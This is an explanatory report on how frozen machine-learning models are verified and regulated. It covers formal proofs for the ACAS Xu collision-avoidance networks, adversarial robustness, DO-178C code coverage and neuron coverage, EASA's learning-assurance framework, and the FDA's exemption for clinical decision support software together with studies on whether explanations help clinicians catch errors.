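A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without listing them. For example, we can prove that the frozen airfield classifier, with weights of −0.7, 1.0 and −0.4, labels every object with a speed between 2 and 3 and a flutter reading between 0 and 1 as a drone. Higher speed raises the sum and higher flutter lowers it, so the sum is lowest at speed 2 and flutter 1. Even there it is 0.9, and the classifier labels any object with a positive sum as a drone.

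Deep networks are harder to analyse because their units switch on and off. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, and each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once the on-off settings are fixed, the network is as simple to analyse as the airfield classifier, but there are up to 2^300 combinations of settings. Katz and colleagues' method, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a stated property. It allows units to break the on-off rule temporarily, and handles a unit's two settings as separate cases only when necessary. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the range.

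Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. They disproved another property by finding an input for which a network contradicted the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Earlier testing had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if every one had gone well, the 3/n rule would only have put the failure rate below two in a million for encounters like those simulated.

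These proofs were slow, and one property of a single network took 50 hours. The tools have improved greatly since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

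A proof covers only the property specified. The standard properties each concern a single advisory, but safety depends on the whole series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) traces encounters backwards, second by second, from situations in which two aircraft at the same altitude are less than 500 feet apart. It reports encounters in which an aircraft that followed the networks' advice reached such a situation, even with perfect sensors, immediate compliance and an intruder that flew straight. To keep the search finite, Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's position, speed and heading to a grid before running the network, which in effect turned the network back into a table. They then refined the grid until they also found failures in the original system.

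It can also be unclear which properties a table should satisfy, even to an inspector who can read every row. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties against the full tables, and four of them failed for at least one table. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the properties were meant for a single network and the first property limits a cost that the decision diagrams do not store. Still, either the tables contain some bad advice or the properties are too strict.

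The properties checked for image networks are more modest. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, and the best program proved all 18 properties the organisers set for it. These properties concern changes to the pixels of particular pictures, from a single pixel to all 150,528 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A proof shows that no change within the stated limits can alter a picture's label. None of the properties covers whether the network can recognise a dog, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make a dog.

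The proving programs make mistakes too. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 entrants in the main track. The winner had one such error and more than 3,000 correct answers. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, had none. An aviation authority that accepted such proofs would also need evidence about the proving program, or a written-out proof that a simpler program could check. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

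### Small changes and memorised answers

Every classifier's output has to change somewhere, as a table's does where the system starts rounding to the next row. A changed label is a fault only if the input still clearly belongs to its original class. Image networks can have this fault on pictures that differ very slightly from ordinary ones.

Suppose a simple classifier adds up 784 grey pixels, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and a certain picture has a sum of 0.5. An attacker changes every pixel by 1% of the range from black to white, always in the direction that lowers the sum. Each change lowers the sum by 0.001, and together they lower it by 0.784, so the sum becomes negative and the label flips, although a person would hardly notice the difference. If the same 1% changes went in random directions, most would cancel out and the sum would typically shift by about 0.03. Tests with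 random noise would therefore almost never find the change an attacker can calculate. For the same reason, the 3/n rule gives no protection against someone who chooses the inputs.

Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained to resist such changes correctly labelled 83.5% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, the competition's winning program could prove that the label would stay correct for only 66.0% of the pictures. It ran out of time on another 6.6%. That leaves about 11% that the network labelled correctly but would mislabel after some change within that limit. Another network, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, correctly labelled only 57.2% of the unaltered pictures and was provably secure on 35.5%. AVSI describes this trade-off, in which a network that responds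 less to small differences is also less able to separate classes that differ only slightly.

The lookup-table picture also suggests that a model simply stores its training examples, and networks can indeed memorise. A large enough network can learn randomly assigned labels, and it will then score perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Memorising was the aim for ACAS Xu, because the table already contained every row the system would consult. The networks' weakness was that they memorised it imperfectly. But memorising the training data does not help a network read new patients' scans. Testers can mistake memory for skill if one scan of a patient is in the training data and another is in the test data, so developers should divide the data by patient instead of by scan.

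### Weights as parameter data

Aircraft software often reads settings, such as the limits for a particular engine, from a separate file. DO-178C calls this data a parameter data item. Under certain conditions, developers may verify the file separately from the program, so they can change a setting without verifying the program again. They must show that each value in the file is correct, that the program properly handles any file with the permitted structure and values, and that they can verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce.

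The ACAS Xu table would suit the rules for parameter data well, since each entry has a meaning and a correct value. Weights look similar because they are also numbers in a file that a program reads. Classing them as parameter data would help by bringing the file under configuration control, which AVSI recommends for fixed weights. It would also close a gap in NATO's ban on self-modifying code, which doesn't cover weights.

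However, no requirement states what value a weight should have. The airfield's two sets of weights, −0.7, 1.0, −0.4 and −0.9, 0.6, −0.8, would both pass any sensible check of permitted values, but only the first labels object B correctly. Developers also cannot verify all the behaviour that an image network's weights produce. On a strict reading of DO-178C, they would therefore have to verify the weights and the program together. On a lax reading, they could stop after checking the file's format and testing the short program that multiplies and adds, but neither step would show whether the aircraft can recognise a runway. These provisions were written for settings, so the mistake would lie with whoever applied them to weights in this way.

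### Evidence for a model that nobody can list

A rule for frozen models should first require the developer to state whether the inputs can be listed. If there are few enough inputs, or if a trusted table exists, the developer should run every case. A developer who replaces a table with a network should also explain why lossless compression would not be adequate.

For other models, the rule should require the developer to define the operating domain precisely enough for two inspectors to agree on whether a given input falls inside it. "Good visibility" is too vague, but "visibility above five kilometres, with the sun at least ten degrees above the horizon" is precise enough. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA wants a quantified bound on generalisation and evidence of stable behaviour across the entire domain, including its extremes. The developer can provide neither without first defining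 the domain.

The test sample then has to represent that domain, including its rare conditions. If gulls flying with a tailwind make up 1% of the objects at the airfield, 1,000 random recordings will contain about ten of them. Even with no failures on those ten, the failure rate on such birds could be as high as 26%, although the overall bound is 0.3%. The engineers should therefore collect extra recordings of these gulls and report those results separately.

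A statistical claim should state its limits. A manufacturer might write that its program missed none of 3,000 cancers in patients drawn at random from five named hospitals in 2026, and that, with 95% confidence, the miss rate for patients like these is below one in 1,000. A sixth hospital could then see that the claim does not automatically cover its own patients. Where an attacker could alter the inputs, the developer needs separate evidence of how the program handles deliberate changes.

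No feasible number of tests can show that a system fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. For functions that must be that reliable, the rule should require other evidence, such as proofs of specific properties together with an independent monitor.

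## Written rules and code coverage in aviation software

Under DO-178C, developers of ordinary aircraft software must show that every piece of code has a purpose and that their tests have exercised it. Both requirements suit programs made of written rules. AVSI says the existing processes require "explicitly specified behavior and traceability down to actual design", which usually means source code.

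### From requirement to code

Suppose an airliner must warn its crew if they are about to land with the wheels up. Engineers turn this into a software requirement that the warning must sound when the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or the flaps are set for landing. They refine it into detailed requirements that specify the sensor signals and how often to check them, and a programmer then writes the code.

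The developers record which code implements each requirement, so an assessor can trace the links in both directions. A requirement with no code means that a function is missing. The assessor can also find code with no requirement, which may do something nobody asked for, such as a forgotten test mode that silences the warning.

The developers also write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run, which is called structural coverage. DO-178C grades software from Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. At Level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the developers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

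The wheels-up warning has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Gear up? | Below 500 feet? | Flaps set for landing? | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Sounds |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Silent |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Silent |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, so the gear must have caused the change. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the altitude in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the flaps. A decision with ten separate conditions typically needs 11 tests instead of 1,024.

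Suppose the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", so the warning sounds only if all three conditions hold. Testing one case with every condition true and one with every condition false gives the expected result both times. Those two tests satisfy Level B for this decision but miss the error. Test 1 exposes it because the faulty program stays silent.

MC/DC is informative here because the program's branches determine its behaviour. To change when the warning sounds, someone has to change the line that contains the conditions, and the four tests check that line closely.

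### Full coverage of a trained model

The frozen airfield classifier needs very little code:

1. Multiply each input by its weight and add up the results.
2. If the sum is positive, output "drone".
3. Otherwise, output "bird".

Two inputs are enough to cover all the code. Object A, the drone with speed 3 and flutter 1, takes the first branch, and a slow bird with speed 1 and flutter 2 takes the second. The decision has only one condition, so these two tests also achieve 100% MC/DC, the standard for the most critical software on an airliner.

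The engineers can then replace the weights without touching the code:

| Weights (constant, speed, flutter) | A: drone (3, 1) | Slow bird (1, 2) | B: drone (2, 1) | MC/DC from the first two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7, 1.0, −0.4 | 1.9, right | −0.5, right | 0.9, right | 100% |
| −2.5, 1.0, 0 | 0.5, right | −1.5, right | −0.5, wrong | 100% |
| 0.7, −1.0, 0.4 | −1.9, wrong | 0.5, wrong | −0.9, wrong | 100% |

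The last set reverses every answer. A tester would notice because both tests fail, but the coverage figure stays the same. The middle set is more worrying because it passes both tests with full coverage, even though it ignores wingbeats and classifies anything faster than 25 metres per second as a drone.

A program that runs a deep network uses the same few lines inside a loop to check each unit's sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. One ordinary input will therefore often cover both outcomes of the check. Many programs use a "maximum" instruction instead, which leaves no branch to cover.

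Tracing also fails, because the flutter weight of −0.4 does not implement any one requirement; every label the classifier produces depends on it. The number has no meaning by itself, since doubling all three weights would leave every label unchanged. In a deep network, engineers could also swap two units in the same layer, along with their connections, and get the same outputs from a differently ordered file. A committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, explains the problem in its slides on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). People design conventional software for other people to read, whereas a machine produces the detailed design of a learned model, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs.

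Developers could avoid these problems by writing the rules themselves, but manufacturers use machine learning largely for tasks where that isn't possible. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give the example of perception in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily solve, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Some researchers tried to keep coverage useful by measuring it inside the neural network. A neuron that outputs zero for some inputs and a positive number for others works somewhat like a branch in code, so a tester might count neurons instead of lines of code. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed a testing tool named DeepXplore and a measure called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

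If a network has four hidden neurons and the first test activates neurons 1 and 3, neuron coverage is 50%. A second test that activates 1 and 2 raises it to 75%, and a third that activates 4 raises it to 100%. Pei and colleagues showed that neuron coverage is at least harder to satisfy than code coverage. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code for every model they examined, but never activated more than 34% of the neurons.

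A measure that is hard to satisfy can still be a poor indicator of faults. The three tests covered only three of the four neurons' 16 possible on-off patterns. An active neuron also does not show that the output is right. In the airfield example, the harm came from the size of the weights, which an on-off count does not measure.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage produces better tests. They took two existing algorithms that alter an input slightly until a network gets it wrong, and added a reward for alterations that activated a wider range of neurons. By varying the strength of this reward, they generated test sets with different levels of coverage. They did this for networks that read handwritten digits, classify small photographs and steer a car, and compared how many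 errors each set provoked, how natural its inputs looked and how evenly the network's wrong answers were spread among the possible labels.

Raising coverage made the tests find fewer errors, look less natural and push the networks towards a few labels. A tester who aimed for a high coverage score would therefore tend to end up with strange pictures that revealed fewer errors.

The experiment counted errors that an algorithm had deliberately provoked, which may differ from those a landing aid makes in fog. A measure that makes a bad target can also still contain some information. Other results support the experiment's findings, though. Yan and colleagues found in the same year that methods guided by coverage uncovered fewer errors than methods that calculate directly how to change the output. Yang and colleagues replicated this finding in 2022 with a larger model and more detailed images.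 In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure based on the spread of outputs across a whole layer, and reported that it tracked the diversity of a set of tests much better. Diverse tests are useful, but developers still need to check whether the system's answers are correct, which measuring activation does not do.

### Learning assurance, step by step

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA accepts that existing methods of development assurance do not suit learning processes. It proposes adding "learning assurance", which begins with the data. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, generalises well enough and is robust.

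Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests check the result against each level up the right. According to EASA, its 2020 neural network project with the company Daedalean adapted the V into a W. The first V goes down to training and back up to a check of the trained model. The second goes down to the aircraft's own hardware and software and back up to a check of the version that will fly. Conventional requirements and system tests remain at the top.

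The developer first defines the operating domain of the learned component. For a camera, this includes properties that would not appear in the aircraft's specification, such as image brightness or the blur caused by vibration. The developer then writes requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labelling and protection from corruption. EASA also wants each data set to be unambiguously traceable to its sources, and every processing step to be reproducible. Although an investigator cannot trace a single weight to a requirement, they can still trace the whole set of weights to a training run and from there to the original recordings.

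The data must be complete and representative. One of EASA's suggested checks for completeness divides the operating domain into boxes and counts the examples in each. With ten bands of speed and ten of flutter, the airfield would have 100 boxes, and the engineers could use the empty ones to decide what to record next. Ten parameters with ten bands each would give ten billion boxes, most of them empty in any data set. EASA concedes that judging completeness takes extensive expert work, and that nobody could list every possible background in an image.

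Representative data contain each kind of case about as often as it occurs in service. Engineers who add recordings of rare gulls to cover missing cases can make the data more complete but less representative, because gulls then appear more common than they are. This is another reason to report results for rare cases separately.

The test set for a safety-related use must share no examples with the training and validation sets, as under the Pentagon's test manual. Before training, the developer specifies the type of model, the learning algorithm, the starting values of the weights and the expected performance. The developer must also confirm that the system cannot learn during operation, because EASA will not yet accept systems that do.

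**A bound on generalisation.** The developer must give a numerical bound on the generalisation gap. EASA gives one formula from statistical learning theory, in which the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, less than

√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

N is the number of training examples. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of model is, and equals the largest number of objects that models of that type could label in every possible way. For the airfield classifier, d is 3. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 0.054, so the error rate in service should be within about 5.4 percentage points of the rate in training.

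For a network with a complexity measure d of one million, a bound of five percentage points would take about 3.5 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data. It therefore also allows bounds based on testing, which do not depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test examples, a standard inequality puts the true error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one at 95% confidence. Both kinds of bound assume that the data resemble what the aircraft will encounter.

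To verify the trained model, the developer runs it on the test set and checks its accuracy, generalisation and robustness. Agogino and colleagues add that someone should confirm that the training process never had access to the test data. They also recommend tests based on the requirements, to see how much of the required behaviour the test data exercise. These tests measure coverage of the operating domain rather than the code, and they would have shown that neither of the two objects in the airfield test was a fast bird.

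**Verification of the implementation.** Engineers then convert the trained model for the aircraft's hardware. Suppose they round the airfield classifier's weights to whole numbers to save memory, which gives −1, 1 and 0. The sum for a bird with speed 1.5 and flutter 2.5 rises from −0.2 to 0.5, so the converted classifier classifies the bird as a drone, even though the code is correct and coverage is still 100%. EASA's process catches such errors by running the test set again on the converted model. The code also goes through the conventional process, including structural coverage.

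If the converted model fails, the developer may have to retrain it. After several rounds of retraining, the model may perform better on the test set than on new examples. A careful developer would reserve some test data for the final version.

EASA's process continues after the system enters service. The component should monitor whether it is still inside its operating domain, detect inputs unlike its training data and record what it does. EASA accepts that some risk may remain after these steps because developers may not be able to explain a model fully, so it asks them to consider additional safeguards.

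### NASA's list and the question of how much is enough

Agogino and colleagues compiled a similar list of evidence for NASA in 2024, to help the FAA and the standards committees. It covers the requirements and operating environment, the model's design and the choice of algorithm, the properties of the data, and the model's integration into the aircraft. The list includes performance results from during development, when the model is complete, and after it is converted into a form that runs on the aircraft. It keeps traceability only "where applicable".

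The list doesn't say how much evidence is sufficient for a given level of risk. This is difficult partly because, as Agogino and colleagues point out, measures of a model's performance do not translate readily into safety objectives. For example, two landing aids could each misread 1% of camera images. The first makes isolated errors, which the next image corrects a fraction of a second later. The second reads almost every runway perfectly but misreads one runway throughout the approach. Only the second is likely to mislead a crew all the way to the ground, even though both have the same error rate.

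Because of this uncertainty, EASA says in Issue 02 that it will initially approve supervised learning only in components below Levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels, the limit is Level D.

These limits make the conflict with MC/DC less pressing, because DO-178C requires MC/DC only at Level A, where EASA does not yet accept learned components. Level C requires only that tests execute every statement, which is even easier than MC/DC for a neural network and reveals no more about its weights.

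### Where the new rules stood in late 2026

None of this was yet a binding rule for learned components. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA's page describes the proposal as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

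In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and systems that operate with a remote human or no human. The consultation closed on 12 August. Until formal rules exist, a manufacturer can use the concept paper as a guide when agreeing on conditions with EASA for an individual project.

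The joint industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, was also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE reported that the first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and they aimed to publish in June 2026. That month's annual report from EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later gave a target of 31 December 2026 and still described the document as a draft. Supporting information, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning were due in June 2027.

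The draft presented in 2025 covered supervised models that do not adapt in service, up to Level C. It left out information security and human factors, which other groups are working on. Developers would apply it to the learned component and continue to use DO-178C for conventional software.

Some of the committee's language still reflects older ideas. EUROCAE's page attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Training can be non-deterministic, since it often begins with random weights, but the frozen models that the standard covers are normally deterministic. There is no sign that this wording affected the draft's requirements, which concern data, performance and the development process.

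A slide from SAE International and EUROCAE describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performing at thresholds and accepting errors. The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means the model makes no more errors than its requirements allow. A wheels-up warning that doesn't follow its rule has a bug, but a landing aid that misreads 1% of images may be performing as the manufacturer promised. Approval should therefore state the permitted error rate and the conditions in which it applies, because a pilot told only that the software is "correct" may expect it never to misread a runway.

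### A rule that its technology outgrew

DO-178C is based on a picture of software development in which people write requirements and programmers turn them into code. That picture was accurate for the software the standard was meant to cover. MC/DC dates from the previous edition, published in 1992, and the committee finished the current edition in 2011, a year before a deep network won an image recognition contest and drew wide attention to the method. NASA had already flown neural networks on its modified F-15, but that was an experimental aircraft flown by test pilots. The coverage requirement therefore does not meet the second condition for a distorted requirement, which is that the picture was false of the systems in scope at the time.

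The old rule also remains useful. Engineers who put an off-the-shelf machine learning library on an aircraft would also install code for dozens of functions their model never uses. Coverage analysis would reveal every line the tests had not run, and tracing would require the engineers to justify or remove each one. They might find an untested routine for handling missing sensor readings, or a debugging mode that replaces the model's output. Such faults could make a well-trained model dangerous, and checks on the training data would not find them.

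Full coverage does not show that even conventional software is right, and no one promised that it would show this for a learned function. If the requirement had set the wheels-up warning at 50 feet instead of 500, the program could pass every test with 100% MC/DC and still warn the crew too late.

This defence is weaker for tracing. An assessor who insisted on tracing every weight to a requirement would block any neural network, however safe, while one who accepted coverage of the inference code as enough would approve any set of weights. Both would be treating a neural network like written software. But the aviation documents give little reason to think that authorities made this mistake. In 2020, AVSI's members, who included the FAA, identified the lack of explicitly specified behaviour as a problem. SAE International issued a statement of concerns about it in 2021, and EASA built learning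 assurance around it.

The picture had a clearer effect on research into neuron coverage, which applied the idea of branch coverage to systems whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers. The researchers were open about the analogy, and others tested it and found it inadequate before any aviation authority had required neuron coverage.

An updated rule should keep structural coverage for the code that runs a model and state that the coverage figure applies only to that code. It should require separate evidence for the weights: the data used to train them, results from independent tests across the operating domain, and results from the same tests repeated on the converted model. An assessor reviewing the airfield classifier would then see "100% MC/DC" beside the program and, on a separate line for the weights, that the tests had included only two objects.

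## Decision-support software whose reasons a clinician can check

An aviation assessor checks software by tracing each part to a written requirement. For some medical software, American law leaves a similar check to the doctor or nurse who uses it. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One of them is clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals prevent, diagnose or treat disease. The FDA does not review such software before it goes on sale if it meets the Act's conditions.

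### The four conditions

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j* sets out the exemption. A piece of software must meet all four conditions:

1. Its developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from an in vitro diagnostic device (which tests samples such as blood), or patterns or signals from a signal acquisition system (such as a heart monitor).
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as peer-reviewed studies and practice guidelines.
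3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about how to prevent, diagnose or treat a disease or condition.
4. Its purpose is to enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, the intent being that the professional does not rely primarily on any of them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

The first condition excludes most FDA-authorised AI, since about three quarters of those devices are for radiology. Fibresolve, the lung-disease program, analyses CT scans, so it would remain a device however well its results were explained. The fourth condition matters mainly for models that work from a patient's records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and single laboratory results.

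All four conditions concern the software's intended purpose. None requires its recommendations to be accurate, or anyone to show that professionals notice the wrong ones. The FDA can bring exempt software back under review if it finds that using it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. To do so, it must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. That evidence may be hard to get, because the developer never had to submit any.

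### An alert and a risk model

Suppose a patient takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and a doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin. The antibiotic slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can then build up and damage the muscles. Simvastatin's label lists clarithromycin among the drugs that must not be taken with it. A simple program stores this as a rule and, when both drugs are on a patient's list, shows a warning with a link to the label.

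The doctor can check everything that matters in about a minute by reading whether the label forbids the combination and asking the patient whether they still take simvastatin. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exemption, lists interaction alerts among its examples of exempt software, provided they also meet the fourth condition. The guidance recommends a direct link to a trusted, up-to-date source.

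Suppose the hospital uses a trained model that estimates the same patient's risk of serious muscle damage over the next 90 days. A very small version, with made-up weights, starts at −7 and adds 0.03 for each year of age, 1.5 for an interacting drug and 0.9 for kidney disease. It converts the sum s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). For a 70-year-old with kidney disease who takes both drugs, the sum is −7 + 2.1 + 1.5 + 0.9 = −2.5, so the risk is 7.6%. Without the interacting antibiotic, it would be 1.8%.

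The doctor can confirm the patient's age, prescriptions and kidney disease, and could redo the sum. But if the weight for the interacting drug should have been 1.0 instead of 1.5, the risk would be 4.7%, and the doctor cannot tell which weight is right. No label or guideline contains the weight, because training produced it from earlier patients' records. A real model may have hundreds of inputs, and the effect of each may depend on the others.

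The "basis" for a recommendation could mean at least four things:

| Possible basis | Interaction alert | Trained risk model |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The label's instruction not to combine the drugs | A formula and weights that appear in no guideline |
| The data | The studies behind the label | The records used in training |
| The validation study | A check that the alert appears for every listed pair of drugs | A comparison of predicted risks with what happened to new patients |
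| An explanation generated afterwards | Unnecessary, because the rule is the reason | A list of the inputs that most affected this patient's score |

A doctor can judge from the data and the validation study how far to trust the model in general, but not whether it is wrong about this patient. An explanation generated afterwards concerns the individual patient and can expose a mistake in the inputs. If "taking simvastatin" is at the top of the explanation's list and the patient stopped last month, the doctor will see the problem.

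Such explanations can also mislead. Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% when a patient takes both drugs and 2% otherwise. Shapley values, a common method, would attribute four of the extra eight points to each drug. A doctor might conclude that stopping the antibiotic would lower the risk by four points, but the model's estimate would fall by all eight. The attribution is correct by the method's definition, but it is the wrong answer to the question the doctor is most likely to ask. It also doesn't show whether the 10% estimate was right.

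### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA first issued final guidance on these conditions in September 2022, and Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) reproduces the text. The agency replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. Neither the 2022 nor the 2026 guidance is binding, and the conditions in the Act did not change.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
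|---|---|---|
| A single risk score | Fails the third condition | Still fails it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth conditions | Fail the fourth |
| How the software reaches its output | A summary of the "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods |
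| Training data and validation results | Developers should describe both | Developers should describe both |

The change to risk scores matters most for AI because many trained models produce scores. In 2022 the FDA classed software as a device if it identified possible opioid addiction from a patient's records, family history and prescriptions, because this was a specific diagnostic output. The 2026 list of devices omits this example. It adds a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against that program. If the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would still review it, because the doctor would have too little time to consider the reasons for the prediction.

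At a town hall in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that software with a single recommendation still fails the third condition. It is therefore legally a device, but the agency has chosen not to enforce the rules for it. Lawyers have sometimes described the change too broadly. For example, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that such software can now count as "non-device".

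The FDA has never treated a trained model as automatically uncheckable. Both editions describe a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and other records. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the fourth condition because the doctor cannot tell which information it uses, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A program whose developer disclosed all of this might pass. When asked about large language models at the town hall, the FDA's Aneesh Deoras said they may also qualify if they sufficiently enable independent review.

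According to the guidance, some developers may need usability tests, but Deoras said the FDA had no specific recommendations on which tests would show that software meets the condition.

Politics explains the revision better than any new picture of machine learning. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 text, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions with no clear basis in the Act. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA issued the new version without seeking public comment, and that the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

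### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

The FDA's main worry about decision support is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Both editions of the guidance support this concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The paper is about time-critical systems in general, so it cannot show whether explanations help doctors. Cooley objects that it predates the smartphone, but its age is a weak objection because automation bias is a human tendency.

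Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In some cases the clinicians also saw a model's predictions. Half of these came from a standard model and half from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, presented as heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

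Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. Explanations thus reduced the loss by about two points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +7.2, so they may have had no effect. Yet the heat maps for the biased model often highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease, a clue that reviewers are supposed to notice.

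In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues showed 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came with either a "local" explanation, which marked the part of the image the advice was based on, or a "global" one, which showed similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, those rates were only 23.6% and 26.1%.

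If the AI were right in 90% of cases, these figures would give an overall accuracy of about 86% with local explanations and 79% with global ones. Local explanations would be the better choice, but only because they made physicians more likely to accept good advice. They did not help physicians reject bad advice, which is the purpose of the fourth condition.

Both experiments used X-rays, and software that analyses X-rays cannot qualify for the exemption. *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections* (Jacobs and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with recommendations more like those of software that can qualify. In it, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing. Wrong recommendations with short, easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate than when they worked alone.

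All three experiments used written or simulated cases, whereas a doctor with a real patient can order another test or ask a colleague. None tested the simplest explanation, a link to a drug label, so the results give no reason to doubt that doctors can check an interaction alert. But they do make it unsafe to assume that showing doctors a trained model's reasons will lead them to catch its mistakes.

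### What the condition protects and what it rewards

Supporters of the fourth condition can argue that it puts responsibility in the right place, because a doctor who can check a recommendation acts as the safeguard, and the FDA should examine the software first if nobody at the bedside can check it. The condition still allows opaque models, but their developers have to present evidence in a review that they work. Without the condition, the developer of the mammogram program could sell it to hospitals without telling anyone which records it used or how it had been tested.

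The opposing argument is that the condition gives developers a reason to produce convincing explanations instead of accurate software. Suppose one model detects 90% of patients who will develop a complication but gives no reasons, and another detects 80% and lists its main inputs. Among 1,000 such patients, the first misses 100 and the second misses 200, yet the second may avoid review. Doctors using the second model would have to find half of the patients it misses to match the first model alone, and the experiments provide no evidence that a list of inputs would help them do that.

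Babic, Gerke and colleagues, who had earlier criticised the FDA's distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms, made a similar argument in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021). They pointed out that explanations generated afterwards come from a second, simpler procedure that approximates the model, so they may not reflect how the model reached its output. They wanted regulators to focus on how well a system performs when its intended users work with it.

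Cooley criticised the 2022 guidance on other grounds. It argued that many physicians have no background in data science, so explaining an algorithm's development to them in plain language could be "an exercise in futility". It also argued that disclosing the inputs and methods would address the FDA's concern about automation bias. The experiments support the first argument, which is hard to reconcile with the second because an explanation that physicians cannot use will not keep them from relying too much on the software.

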